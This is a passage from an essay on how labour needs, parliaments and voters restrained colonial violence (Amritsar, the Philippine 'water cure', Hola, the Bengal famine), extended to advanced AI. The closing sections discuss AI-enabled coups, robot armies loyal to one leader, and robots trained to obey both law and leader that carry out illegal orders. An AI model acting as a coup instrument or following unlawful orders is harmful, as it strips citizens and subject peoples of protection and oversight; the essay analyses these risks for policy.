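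The historian Isabel Hull focuses on the army in *Absolute Destruction* (2005). She argues that German officers had learned to seek total victory in a single battle, and that when the battle at the Waterberg failed to deliver it, they kept escalating until the pursuit became extermination. Civilians could not easily stop an army that answered only to the Kaiser. Jürgen Zimmerer gives more weight to racism and to the intentions Trotha brought with him. He sees the campaign as a planned race war, and the pass laws as part of a wider attempt to build a state on racial privilege.

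Hull's account fits the sequence of events better, since Trotha gave the order seven weeks after the failed battle. Zimmerer's better explains why the army treated a whole people, including children, as the enemy. On either account, the decision was made by Trotha, a general who did not run a farm or answer to voters. Leutwein's need for labourers could not restrain him because he did not share it.

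### Which kinds of need protected people

The need for labour protected people from killing and neglect only when whoever gave the orders would bear the loss. A rubber agent on a short contract did not bear it, and neither did an army officer guarding prisoners. Need gave much weaker protection against forced labour, because an overseer could threaten workers without losing their labour. To resist force, workers had to be able to leave, or to do work that an overseer could not easily judge or compel.

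The copper mines of Katanga, in the south of the Belgian Congo, came closer to meeting these conditions. Until the mid-1920s the company, Union Minière, relied on recruiters who brought in men from far away for short periods, often under pressure from officials, and many of them died. Recruitment was expensive, and the men had barely learned the work when they left. From the late 1920s the company offered three-year contracts, let workers bring their wives, and spent more on food, housing and doctors, and death rates fell steeply.

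The company had not become liberal. It still paid Africans a fraction of what it paid Europeans, and when its African workers went on strike for higher wages in December 1941, soldiers fired on them at Elisabethville and killed dozens.

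## When voters and parliaments at home checked colonial violence

When soldiers shot the strikers at Elisabethville in 1941, Germany had occupied Belgium, so no parliament was sitting in Brussels to question the shooting. Even in peacetime, a parliament could protect colonial subjects only if people at home learned of the abuse, enough of them objected, and the objectors could punish whoever was responsible. Officials also had to expect all this before they acted, or the punishment would come too late for the victims.

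An officer's risk of punishment was the product of the probabilities of the first three steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public hears of half of all massacres, objects to half of those, and gets somebody punished in half the cases where it objects. The officer then has a 12.5 percent chance of punishment. If censors cut the share of massacres the public hears of from 50 percent to 10 percent, his risk falls to 2.5 percent, even though the voters are just as humane as before.

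### Leaders and the people who can remove them

Selectorate theory explains why this chain is weak when the victims cannot vote. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assuming that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A dictator who needs only a few hundred generals and officials can buy them with money and monopolies. A prime minister who needs millions of voters could give each of them almost nothing that way, so it is cheaper to please them with things everybody enjoys, such as safe streets and low prices.

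On this account, democracies govern their own citizens well because leaders need the support of so many of them to stay in office. Colonial subjects neither help choose the leader nor keep him in power. A prime minister loses no votes among them if soldiers shoot them, and may gain some at home if shooting costs less than negotiating. Bueno de Mesquita has used the example of Leopold II, who was a fairly liberal king in Belgium, where he needed wide support, and a murderous ruler in the Congo, where he did not. The theory also predicts that democratic leaders will avoid wars they might lose, because they can lose office if defeated, but this gives them no reason to avoid attacking a much weaker people.

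Voters can still care about strangers. If enough of them hate cruelty, a leader can offer to end it, as the British abolitionists showed. But colonial subjects then depend on the sympathy and attention of people who have many other things to vote about.

### Amritsar

In April 1919, protests in the Punjab against a law extending wartime powers of detention turned violent, and crowds in Amritsar killed five Europeans. Three days later, on 13 April, Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led troops to the Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed ground where thousands were holding a meeting he had banned. They opened fire without warning. Winston Churchill, then war secretary, told the Commons that they fired for eight or ten minutes on an unarmed crowd trying to run away, according to Hansard (1920), Parliament's official record. The troops stopped when they had just enough ammunition left to get back safely.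 The official count was 379 dead, and Indian estimates were much higher.

The authorities in India knew the rough scale of the killing almost at once. A telegram of 14 April put the dead at about 200. Hansard's *Punjab Disturbances* records that Lord Salisbury read it out in the House of Lords fifteen months later, to correct a former official who remembered a figure of about fifty. The British press took up the case in earnest only in December 1919, after Dyer had testified to an inquiry under Lord Hunter, a Scottish judge. He told it that he had wanted to make an impression on the whole Punjab, and that he would have used machine guns if his armoured cars could have entered the enclosure.

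All the members of the Hunter inquiry, British and Indian, condemned Dyer. The commander-in-chief in India removed him from his post and told him he would not get another one in India, which put him on half-pay. Churchill thought the army should also have forced him to retire. But Dyer's superiors had approved of the shooting at the time, and the cabinet decided that this ruled out further discipline. Lord Milner, the colonial secretary, pointed out that Dyer had only fourteen months left to serve and called the consequences the lightest possible.

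Parliament voted on the case in July 1920. In the Commons, critics on both sides moved to cut the salary of Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, by £100. The Labour Party, which thought the government had been too soft on Dyer, lost by 247 votes to 37, and Dyer's supporters, who thought it had been too hard on him, lost by 230 to 129. The Lords voted by 129 to 86 for a motion calling the handling of the case unjust to Dyer.

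The elected house upheld the censure and the unelected one deplored it, which seems to support the democratic explanation, though the public was less clearly on the government's side than the Commons vote suggests. On the day of that debate the *Morning Post*, a conservative newspaper, opened a fund for Dyer that raised about £26,000 (Sharma, 2019, *Rudyard Kipling gave £10 for Dyer fund*). The historian Kim Wagner found that people from all walks of life gave to it, according to Business Standard's *Jallianwala Bagh*. No comparable British fund helped the families of the dead.

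Edward Carson, Dyer's main defender in the Commons, warned that no officer would do his duty if he had to ask himself what the House would say six months later. His complaint is quite good evidence that officers might take the threat of parliamentary criticism seriously, but it is less certain what they would learn from it. The government had approved 36 of the 37 shootings during the disturbances, and 1914-1918-online's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre* notes that the aerial bombing of Gujranwala and the public floggings in Amritsar drew less condemnation. According to the London Review of Books, a friend told Dyer that he had suffered less for what he had done than for what he had said. An officer could conclude either that he should kill fewer people or that he should keep quiet about his reasons.

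Ministers also said openly that they worried about losing Indian cooperation. Montagu asked the Commons whether it wanted to hold India by terrorism or by goodwill. Churchill said that Britain, with 70,000 British troops in India, had far more military power there than in 1857, but that force would not be enough. He pointed to Egypt, where every class had turned against the British the year before. Milner came closest to arguing from principle alone. He accepted that the massacre had probably helped to restore order quickly, but still condemned it. Yet even he thought that such acts would undermine British authority in the end.

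The light penalty itself became a grievance for many Indians. The Indian National Congress counted the failure to prosecute Dyer as part of the "Punjab wrong", one of the reasons Gandhi gave for starting non-cooperation later in 1920. Officers did remember the case, and Charles Gwynn used it in his book on imperial policing as an example of using more force than the situation required.

### The water cure

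Americans learned of torture in the Philippines sooner than Britons learned of Amritsar, and did less about it. The United States bought the islands from Spain after defeating it in 1898, then fought for three years to suppress the republic Filipinos had declared. According to Kramer's *The Water Cure* (2017), hundreds of thousands of Filipinos and about 4,000 Americans died in the war. The army censored telegrams but not the mail, and in May 1900 an Omaha newspaper printed a soldier's letter about the "water cure", in which soldiers pinned a prisoner down and poured water into his mouth and nose until he gave up information.

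That was six months before a presidential election in which the Democrats called imperialism the most important issue. Opponents of the war hesitated to use such letters because they expected to be accused of treason, and President McKinley won a second term. A Senate committee controlled by supporters of the war began hearings only in January 1902. William Howard Taft, who headed the civil government in the islands, admitted that soldiers had used the water cure. Elihu Root, the secretary of war, sent the committee a report with 44 pages on American abuses and almost 400 on trials of Filipinos for cruelty.

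In April a former sergeant, Charles Riley, told the senators that soldiers under Captain Edwin Glenn had tortured the mayor of Igbaras, Joveniano Ealdama, twice in one day and then burned the town. Root ordered a court martial the next day, but the army moved the trial from San Francisco to the Philippines, far from the American witnesses. Ealdama, who was serving ten years' hard labour for helping the rebels, came from prison to testify. The court found Glenn guilty, suspended him for a month and fined him fifty dollars.

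General Jacob Smith had ordered his men to kill everyone on the island of Samar who could bear arms, including boys of ten. A court martial reprimanded him, and he had to retire early. The army's chief legal officer protested that Glenn's sentence was inadequate, but his protest had no effect. On 4 July 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt declared the war won, and the following February the committee voted to end its inquiry. Kramer (2008), introducing *The Water Cure*, describes the torture as "tolerated and under-punished", though historians know of no formal approval from top officials in Washington.

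The hearings came too late to change the war much, because the last important Filipino general surrendered the same week Riley testified. A later massacre is a better test of whether officers learned from them to expect punishment. In March 1906, American troops under General Leonard Wood killed at least 600 Muslim Filipinos, including women and children, who had taken refuge in the crater of Bud Dajo. Newspapers and Democratic politicians protested, but Roosevelt congratulated Wood, who became the army's chief of staff four years later.

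The need for Filipino partners probably did more to soften American rule than political pressure at home. Taft relied on wealthy Filipinos who had formed a party to help end the war. While he was describing their work, a senator interrupted to ask about torture. In July 1902 Congress promised the islands an elected assembly. Few poor Filipinos could vote for it, but it gave the educated elite a reason to work with the Americans.

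### Kenya and the Hola deaths

By the 1950s British officials understood that news of colonial violence could lead voters and parliament to restrain them, and they planned around it. According to The Conversation, Kenya's attorney general advised the governor in a 1953 letter that "if we are going to sin, we must sin quietly". Other accounts date the letter to June 1957, when he was drafting rules on how far guards could go in beating detainees. The rules set some limit, but camp staff regularly exceeded it. Linebaugh (2025), in *Curating the Colonial Past*, traces how the administration reorganised its record-keeping during the Mau Mau rising, partly to protect its secrets.

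Dependence on local partners made accountability harder in Kenya. Arthur Young, a new police commissioner, began investigating murders by loyal chiefs and the Home Guard in 1954, and officials feared that prosecutions would drive these men away from the government. Young resigned, and in January 1955 the governor announced that the authorities would not prosecute loyalists for past crimes.

On 3 March 1959, guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven detainees to death for refusing to work. The government first blamed contaminated drinking water, but an inquest found that the men had died of their injuries. Hansard's *Hola Detention Camp* records a member of parliament describing the written plan of Cowan, a senior prison officer, for guards to take unwilling detainees to the site by force and make them work. Nobody stood trial, and the commandant had to retire but kept his gratuity.

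Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, received the disciplinary report on the camp's commanders on 1 July, according to Hansard (1959). Members of Parliament received his conclusions on 23 July and began the main debate on them four days later, after ten at night and just before the summer recess. Enoch Powell, a Conservative later notorious for a speech against immigration, attacked his own government. According to New Statesman's *Enoch Powell, 1959* (2010), he rejected the idea that the men's deaths mattered less because they were rebels. He also refused to put all the blame on the camp. He argued that Britain could not have one standard for Africa and another at home, the same objection Burke had made to "geographical morality" 170 years earlier.

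Voters did not punish the Conservatives, who won the October 1959 general election with a larger majority. But Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, replaced Lennox-Boyd with Iain Macleod, who ended the state of emergency in January 1960 and opened talks that led to African majority rule. Macleod later wrote that Hola had convinced him the old methods could not continue. He also wrote that moving any more slowly towards independence would have led to terrible bloodshed. It is hard to say how much weight he gave to each concern, and events in Nyasaland and the Belgian Congo were further reasons to change policy.

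The courts took another half-century to act. In 2011 the High Court let the elderly Kenyans' claim for torture go ahead, after David Anderson's evidence had helped uncover the hidden colonial files. Britain settled with 5,228 claimants in 2013 for £19.9 million, including legal costs. A larger group of about 40,000 lost their case in 2018, mainly because so much time had passed.

Concealment explains only part of the delay. Before he could have known what officials had removed, Anderson told Times Higher Education that there was no formal cover-up and that the records were freely available. HapaKenya (2016) still argues that people have exaggerated the secrecy. Labour members such as Barbara Castle had been raising killings and torture in the Commons since the mid-1950s, and newspapers had reported them. British voters had heard enough to object, but most did not, and the people killed at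 Hola had no vote with which to put pressure on them.

### Famine in Bengal

The best-known claim that votes save lives comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The government learns from newspapers that people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to feed them. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence, while China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people under a government that censored bad news and faced no opposition party. Famine is a useful addition to the three cases because a government can let it happen without ordering any act of cruelty.

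Amartya Sen was nine when famine struck Bengal in 1943 and killed between two and three million people. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, a cyclone had damaged the crop, and the authorities had removed boats and rice from the coast so that invaders could not use them. Wartime spending also drove up prices. Sen argued that Bengal had nearly enough food but that rural labourers could no longer afford it. Other economists think the harvest was much worse than he believed.

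On either view, imported grain would have helped, but the war cabinet in London, which controlled the shipping, repeatedly refused or reduced requests for ships. Its members answered to British voters, whose own food also came by sea. Bengal's elected ministry gave its people some representation, but only a minority of adults could vote for it, the British governor had forced out its chief minister in March 1943, and it had no control over shipping.

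The treatment of Calcutta supports the dependence explanation, because the government fed the people it needed for the war. Officials arranged cheap rice for workers in the city's war industries and government offices, and buying that rice in the countryside helped raise its price to more than the people who grew it could afford.

Publicity eventually had some effect. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in the streets. That autumn, after people had been starving for months, a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, brought in the army to distribute food.

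Sen's claim that democracy prevents famine needs some care when applied to empires. British India went about 35 years before 1943 without a major famine because its officials, whom Indians could not remove, had rules for spotting hunger early and offering paid relief work. Ireland elected about a hundred members of parliament when its potato crop failed in the 1840s, yet about a million people died. Few Irishmen could vote, and British members heavily outnumbered Irish ones. The two cases suggest that a government can prevent famine without elections, and that a minority of seats in the ruling country's parliament may not be enough to prevent one.

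### Conscience or cost

Voters may turn against a colonial war because it is cruel or because it is killing their sons. The political scientist Gil Merom combined the two motives in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), drawing on France's war in Algeria and Israel's in Lebanon. He argued that a democracy fighting a much weaker enemy needs its citizens as soldiers, and that many educated citizens will tolerate neither heavy casualties nor great brutality. The government can lose fewer soldiers by bombing villages, but that outrages citizens' consciences, and sending in more infantry to spare civilians gets more soldiers killed. If the objectors have enough political influence, the government has to give up the war.

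This describes well how some democracies came to leave, but it is less convincing as a claim that they fight gently. MacDonald found that democracies in colonial wars targeted civilians about as often as other states did. Jason Lyall compared democracies with similar autocracies in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) and found that democracies were no more likely to lose.

Merom's argument depends on governments needing citizens to fight. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley argued that voters will support more wars, and more expensive armed forces, if those forces rely more on equipment and less on soldiers, and richer people pay for it. In an invented example, everyone pays the same rate of tax, the average income is £50,000 and the middle voter earns £30,000. A war that costs an average of £1,000 a head costs that voter £600. If he and everyone else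 value winning at £800 each, he will vote for the war even though the country as a whole loses by it. Conscription removes this advantage because poor families' sons are as likely to die as rich families' sons.

Caverley thinks this explains why the United States used so much firepower in Vietnam, even though firepower often did more harm than good there. He also applies the argument to Britain after the electoral reforms of 1867 and 1884, which would help explain why a wider franchise did not make the empire more peaceful. The theory assumes that voters judge a war mainly by what they themselves stand to gain or lose, so it explains little about why the Sheffield cutlers, or anyone else, would accept a loss to stop an injustice.

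There is direct evidence that personal risk changes opinions. In 1969 the United States began choosing conscripts by a lottery of birthdays, so luck alone put some young men in much greater danger of going to Vietnam than others. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men of the same age and schooling and found that those with unlucky numbers became more opposed to the war. Conscience cannot explain this difference, because the war was equally cruel whatever a man's birthday, though it may well explain why many men with lucky numbers also opposed the war.

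Some apparent democratic restraint is therefore also material dependence, on the metropole's own soldiers and taxpayers. It protects subject peoples only incidentally, when fighting them would burden voters more than sparing them, and a government can weaken it by finding others to fight or pay. The soldiers who fired at Amritsar were Indians and Gurkhas, and Indian taxpayers paid for them. Lord Cranborne, later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, saw the danger in 1867, when Britain was about to send Indian troops to Abyssinia. He told the Commons that he did not want India treated as a barracks from which Britain could draw soldiers without paying for them, because having to pay was the only check on "the temptation to engage in little wars".

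## What would restrain a democracy that AI had freed from needing foreign subjects

Cranborne feared an army that Britain could use without paying for it. In 1867 that army was still made up of Indians, whom Britain had to recruit, feed and keep loyal. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now expect machines to do the work of soldiers, clerks and labourers. If they are right, a democracy could one day control foreign people without needing their work. Past empires rarely did this outside settler frontiers and small islands.

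Democracies rule few foreign peoples today. The question is what might happen if one occupied a country, took over a mining region, wanted an inhabited island for a base, or kept a weak foreign government in power from a distance.

### Rulers who need nobody

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy going, and this dependence spreads power through a society. The paper argues that advanced AI could replace all these people with systems loyal to a single leader. Such systems would be far beyond today's, able to outperform the best human experts and to control robots that can do a soldier's or a labourer's job. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs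 $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no coup. Citizens influence their government deliberately by voting, and also without trying to, because it depends on their taxes, labour and willingness to obey. The paper suggests that this second influence may be the greater one, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent. The nearest thing to an exception is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and has less need to listen to its people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble it.

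Both works are mainly about rulers and their own citizens, so applying them to foreign peoples is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a people without a vote has only the second kind of influence to lose. Forethought comes close to making the same inference when it warns that whoever staged a coup in the leading AI country might go on to control the rest of the world. But that ruler would be a dictator, and a working democracy might behave differently.

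In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but catastrophic future in which a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, supply much of the world's mental labour. Developing countries could not build rival systems and might have little to bargain with except rare minerals. The companies could also cut off a foreign country's AI, which would amount to a strike. The subjects would then depend on the metropole, as the Nizam of Hyderabad came to depend on British troops. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

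He also describes a milder future in which advanced AI is cheap enough for every country to run its own. He thought this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that cost relatively little to develop.

Other writers doubt that machines will replace people so completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like Kulveit's, which it says assume uninterrupted technical progress. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, points out that commercial AI works well where data are plentiful and institutions are stable, and that war offers neither. New machines also create work for the people who supply, repair and correct them.

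These are good reasons to expect replacement to come late and unevenly. They are less reassuring about occupied territory, because the same article predicts that armies will use AI mostly in more settled surroundings, and warns that it may contribute to unnoticed suffering in long, limited conflicts. Holding down a foreign population is often such a conflict.

### How much replacement has happened

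In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones. According to *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026), the machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive line while soldiers steered them from elsewhere, without a single Ukrainian on the battlefield. Both sides in that war have also used fully autonomous drones, which have killed people. But in June 2026 Severini wrote that humans still predominated in combat. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, and jamming is so common that both armies now use fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range.

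Governing a district is also a different job from taking a trench, because an official has to know who owns which field and who is lying about it. Software has taken over some of the office work of war. Project Maven, an American military program for targeting and planning, grew from a $70 million contract to $1.5 billion, and American forces used it in their recent war with Iran. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the major AI companies, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI now writes most of the code at those companies. He describes lasting, large-scale job losses as a possibility, not as something that has already happened. A government that occupied a foreign country now would still need a great many people.

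Severini mainly argues that governments that depend less on citizens come to depend more on companies. During the Iran war, the Pentagon haggled with SpaceX over the satellite service that controlled some of its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

Engineers can also refuse to take part, as soldiers could. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. But engineers would protect a foreign population only if they cared about it. Their refusal also gives them little leverage if the government can replace their company, just as a chief had little leverage if a rival was willing to take his place. Palantir took over the work that Google gave up.

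### What a democracy might still want abroad

The leverage Carvalho thinks rare minerals might provide would mostly belong to governments. If robots do the digging, the people who live above the ore have nothing to withhold. Their own government may not need them either, once it can live on payments for the minerals. If a foreign power ruled the area directly, the inhabitants would be in the way, as the people of Bikini were.

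An occupier would also want its subjects' consent, or at least their acquiescence. Hostile people can cut cables, block roads and wreck machinery, and drones have not yet led people to accept a foreign government as legitimate. As long as sabotage is easy and guarding against it is expensive, the occupier has a reason to offer something in return for peace.

The need for local people's consent may well outlast the need for their labour. An employer needs workers alive and nearby, but a mine owner who fears sabotage can prevent it either by winning the local people's consent or by expelling them all. The need for consent therefore protects a population only if something else rules out expulsion.

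### What the history predicts

AI could make local people easier to replace, by translating, keeping accounts and patrolling roads. It could also make them easier to punish for refusing to cooperate. Either change would reduce the most that a ruler who cares only about gain would concede to them. An interpreter who was irreplaceable in 1900, for example, would now compete with software that costs almost nothing.

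But the same machines would remove the motive for some of the worst colonial abuses. The rubber companies in the Congo took hostages because they wanted rubber that only people could gather. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer with no use for workers' effort would not pay to coerce them. No government would conscript villagers to build a railway if robots could build it better and more cheaply.

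The main remaining dangers would be expulsion from land the metropole wanted and neglect everywhere else. Neglect can be as deadly as forced labour, as it was for the rural labourers of Bengal in 1943.

Under indirect rule, officials who were short of troops left violence to local allies. Machines might also reduce this violence. Officials with plenty of drones would not need these allies and could not blame them for a massacre. Whether fewer people died would then depend on what the officials themselves wanted.

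Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that autocracies today are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. This is partly true of empires. Ludwig von Estorff closed the camp on Shark Island for reasons of conscience, though many of the prisoners were already dead.

But soldiers rarely refused orders for the sake of foreigners. The troops at Amritsar kept firing until their commander stopped them. The Congo companies and the government of Queensland recruited armed men from distant districts, who had no ties to the people they attacked. The French conscripts who refused to follow the rebel generals in 1961 were defending the government in Paris and their own chance of going home. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would therefore remove less protection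 from a subject people than from a country's own citizens, whom soldiers have more often sided with.

The loss of human witnesses could matter more. Americans learned about the water cure from a soldier's letter and a former sergeant's testimony, and Edmund Morel became suspicious of the Congo trade while working as a shipping clerk. An automated force would have fewer people who could tell a newspaper what they had seen. It would probably have far more cameras, and their recordings could be better evidence than anyone's memory, provided someone outside the government could obtain them.

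### Why a democracy might hold back anyway

Optimists can fairly say that the worst cases are old. In 1850 most British adults could not vote, California's Indians could not testify against a white person, and few Europeans thought that ruling other peoples needed justifying. Most democracies now have universal suffrage, and a government seeking a colony would have to defend colonial rule, which nearly every state has formally rejected.

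That rejection is also part of international law. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that all peoples have a right to self-determination. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Two human rights treaties of 1966 made the right binding on the states that joined them and prohibited depriving a people of its own means of subsistence.

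The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 deals with both dangers that AI would leave. It forbids an occupying power from deporting the inhabitants and requires it to provide food and medicine as far as its means allow. A country that AI had made rich could provide more, so it would owe more to the people it occupied.

Foreigners can sometimes go to court as well, an option the Herero did not have in 1904. In 2008 the United States Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention before American judges. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights bound Britain when its soldiers killed civilians in Basra, in southern Iraq.

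The electorate has changed too. Many British and French citizens have parents or grandparents who were colonial subjects, and Commonwealth citizens who live in Britain can vote in its general elections. If a government mistreated people in a former colony, some of its own voters might be their relatives.

Wealth may be the best reason for hope. If supporting a subject people cost £1 billion a year and the metropole's national income were £3 trillion, the support would take about 0.03 percent of that income. If AI multiplied the income by ten, the share would fall to 0.003 percent. Even voters with very weak convictions could then agree to pay. Amodei expects rapid growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, though he was writing mainly about income support for people who lose their jobs. Britain and New Zealand already pay small bills of this kind for St Helena and Tokelau respectively.

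This argument works better for money than for land. AI needs electricity, data centres and metals, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. If growth made the metropole ten times richer and a piece of inhabited land ten times more valuable, leaving the people there alone would cost the metropole the same share of its income as before. A very rich democracy might therefore give people food and houses but still insist that they move.

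The legal protections also have gaps, some of which machines could widen. Britain removed the Chagos islanders after the United Nations had declared a right to self-determination. The Basra ruling depended partly on British soldiers being on the ground and exercising authority there. In 2001 the same court had refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of Belgrade, because people killed from the air were not within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. Victims of a drone force might be in the same position. The court took a broader view of jurisdiction in 2025, in a case about Russia's attacks on Ukraine, so this gap may be closing in Europe.

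Parliaments can also restrict access to the courts. In 2021 the British parliament set a six-year limit on most claims for injury or death in overseas military operations. The elderly Kenyans who won their settlement in 2013 had waited about half a century.

### The case for letting democracies lead

Some people think the greater danger is that an autocracy will get very powerful AI first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a conflict between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party could combine that advantage with its existing surveillance and end up with a worldwide dictatorship, so he wants to arm democracies with AI, "carefully and within limits". Anthropic likewise said after the 2025 AI summit in Paris that democracies needed to keep the lead in AI.

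Amodei ranks democracies that compete in AI second on his list of dangers, after the Chinese government, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the usual safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of an autonomous army.

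Some critics suspect Amodei's motives and, The Decoder reports, point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* questions his logic, calling it strange to justify American weapons by the danger of Chinese repression when Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Amodei could reply that a government with such weapons would also use them abroad, which is his main reason for wanting democracies to have them.

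The historical evidence modestly supports him. Democracies committed mass killings in a smaller share of their colonial wars than other states did, and Goldsmith and He found that they were less likely to go to war with colonies that were becoming independent. A people that had to live under one AI power or another would have some reason to prefer the democracy.

That comparison between two masters, however, gives little idea of how the better one would behave. Amodei's rule plainly excludes mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens, but it is harder to tell what it forbids abroad, because France tortured prisoners during the Algerian war without becoming an autocracy and held free elections throughout.

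A democracy with a lead big enough to defeat every autocracy would also have no serious rival. Subject peoples have sometimes benefited from foreign criticism, as when Ghana complained about Portuguese forced labour. But if Scarinzi is right that fear of a rival makes colonial wars more brutal, they would also gain something if the democracy had no rival to fear.

### Why voters might stop objecting

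Pessimists start from the reasons voters have had for opposing colonial wars. Merom thought that casualties and conscience together led voters to oppose them, and Caverley thought that voters accept more war when machines do the fighting and richer people pay. Robots would eliminate casualties among the democracy's own soldiers.

Suppose 55 percent of voters oppose an occupation, 30 percent because it is cruel and 25 percent because their soldiers die and they pay taxes for it. If machines make the occupation cheap and safe for the occupiers, the second group loses its reason to object, and the occupation continues even though nobody has become crueller. The remaining 30 percent could still win if they were well organised and the main parties were closely matched, as the Dissenters did against slavery with a smaller share of the vote.

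James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested part of this argument in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). In survey experiments, they gave Americans short descriptions of military operations, randomly varying details such as whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. People were generally more willing to support force when it involved drones, but the effect was limited and depended on the circumstances. They also still cared about civilian deaths.

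Because participants were randomly assigned a description, the weapon itself must have caused the difference. But the operations were hypothetical, and supporting a drone strike is different from supporting years of rule over a foreign people. The experiments may understate the danger, because everyone who answered had just read about the operation, while many voters might never hear of a war in which none of their own soldiers died. Severini expects wars with few casualties to become more acceptable and even routine, though he offers this as an argument, not a finding.

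### Leaders who need their own citizens less

AI may also weaken voters' control over the government. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature on why elites agreed to share power. Von Knebel gives most weight to economic development and greater equality, the need for willing soldiers, and the growing value of educated workers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. He is less convinced that fear of armed citizens was the main cause. Automation could remove the need for both soldiers and workers, and he thinks mass automation of labour and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy.

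If he is right, imperial governments have been accountable to their citizens at home partly because they needed them materially. A change that freed a government from needing foreign subjects could also free it from needing its own citizens, and both protections would weaken at once. In the two-by-two table, the country would start in the cell with the unknown score and drift towards the cell for autocracies that do not need their subjects, which had the highest harm score.

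Carvalho expects conscience to do little to restrain the powerful. In his worst case, rich families own robots that produce everything they want, so the families no longer meet, employ or depend on ordinary people, and stop feeling any obligation to them. He was describing how these families might treat their own compatriots, and they seem unlikely to feel more for foreigners.

Democracy may not decay so easily. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it was a stable one before it found the oil. Citizens who already have the vote can use it to protect that right. But all three countries still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, and no democracy has yet had to survive without that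 need.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace people who could refuse, one remedy is to build systems that also refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors call this "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Human agents must obey the law whatever their employers tell them, because employers could otherwise profit from crimes committed for them.

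Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. In one of its scenarios for how this could fail, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

A well-designed AI system could be more dependable than human conscience, which seldom saved anyone in the colonies. It would not act out of fear or revenge, and it could refuse an order before anyone had died. But every copy would make the same judgement. In a regiment, one officer may object when the others do not, but if a system wrongly accepts an order, thousands of identical machines will carry it out.

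A greater difficulty for subject peoples is that much of what empires did was legal. The emergency regulations in Malaya allowed soldiers to shoot captured insurgents who tried to escape, and the German regulations of 1907 made the Herero wear numbered badges. An AI system that followed the colonial law of the day would have enforced both. To decide whether expelling the Chagos islanders was legal, it would have had to predict how British judges would rule decades later, and those judges disagreed.

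*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes another limit. Lawmakers wrote existing laws for humans, and some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful at the speed and scale of a machine. A policeman who notices which neighbours visit each other does little damage, but a system that recorded every visit in a province could identify the organisers of any strike or protest before it began. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software.

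The developer would have to build in the refusal, and the government that bought the system would have to leave it there. But the system is supposed to refuse that same government's orders, and the government could demand a version without the restriction. Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

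These rules could stop a president who defied the law, but a parliament could still change the law. If a majority voted to remove an island's inhabitants, a law-following machine would remove them, unless its designers had also told it to obey treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and the government had agreed to buy it on those terms.

### Outside inspectors

Inspectors could check how a government's systems behave and what they have done. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would require qualified third parties to test the most capable AI models before release, and would let the government block any that were too dangerous. The tests, meant to protect the public from dangerous products, would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up those risks. They would not examine how a government treated people abroad, and the government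 itself would enforce the results.

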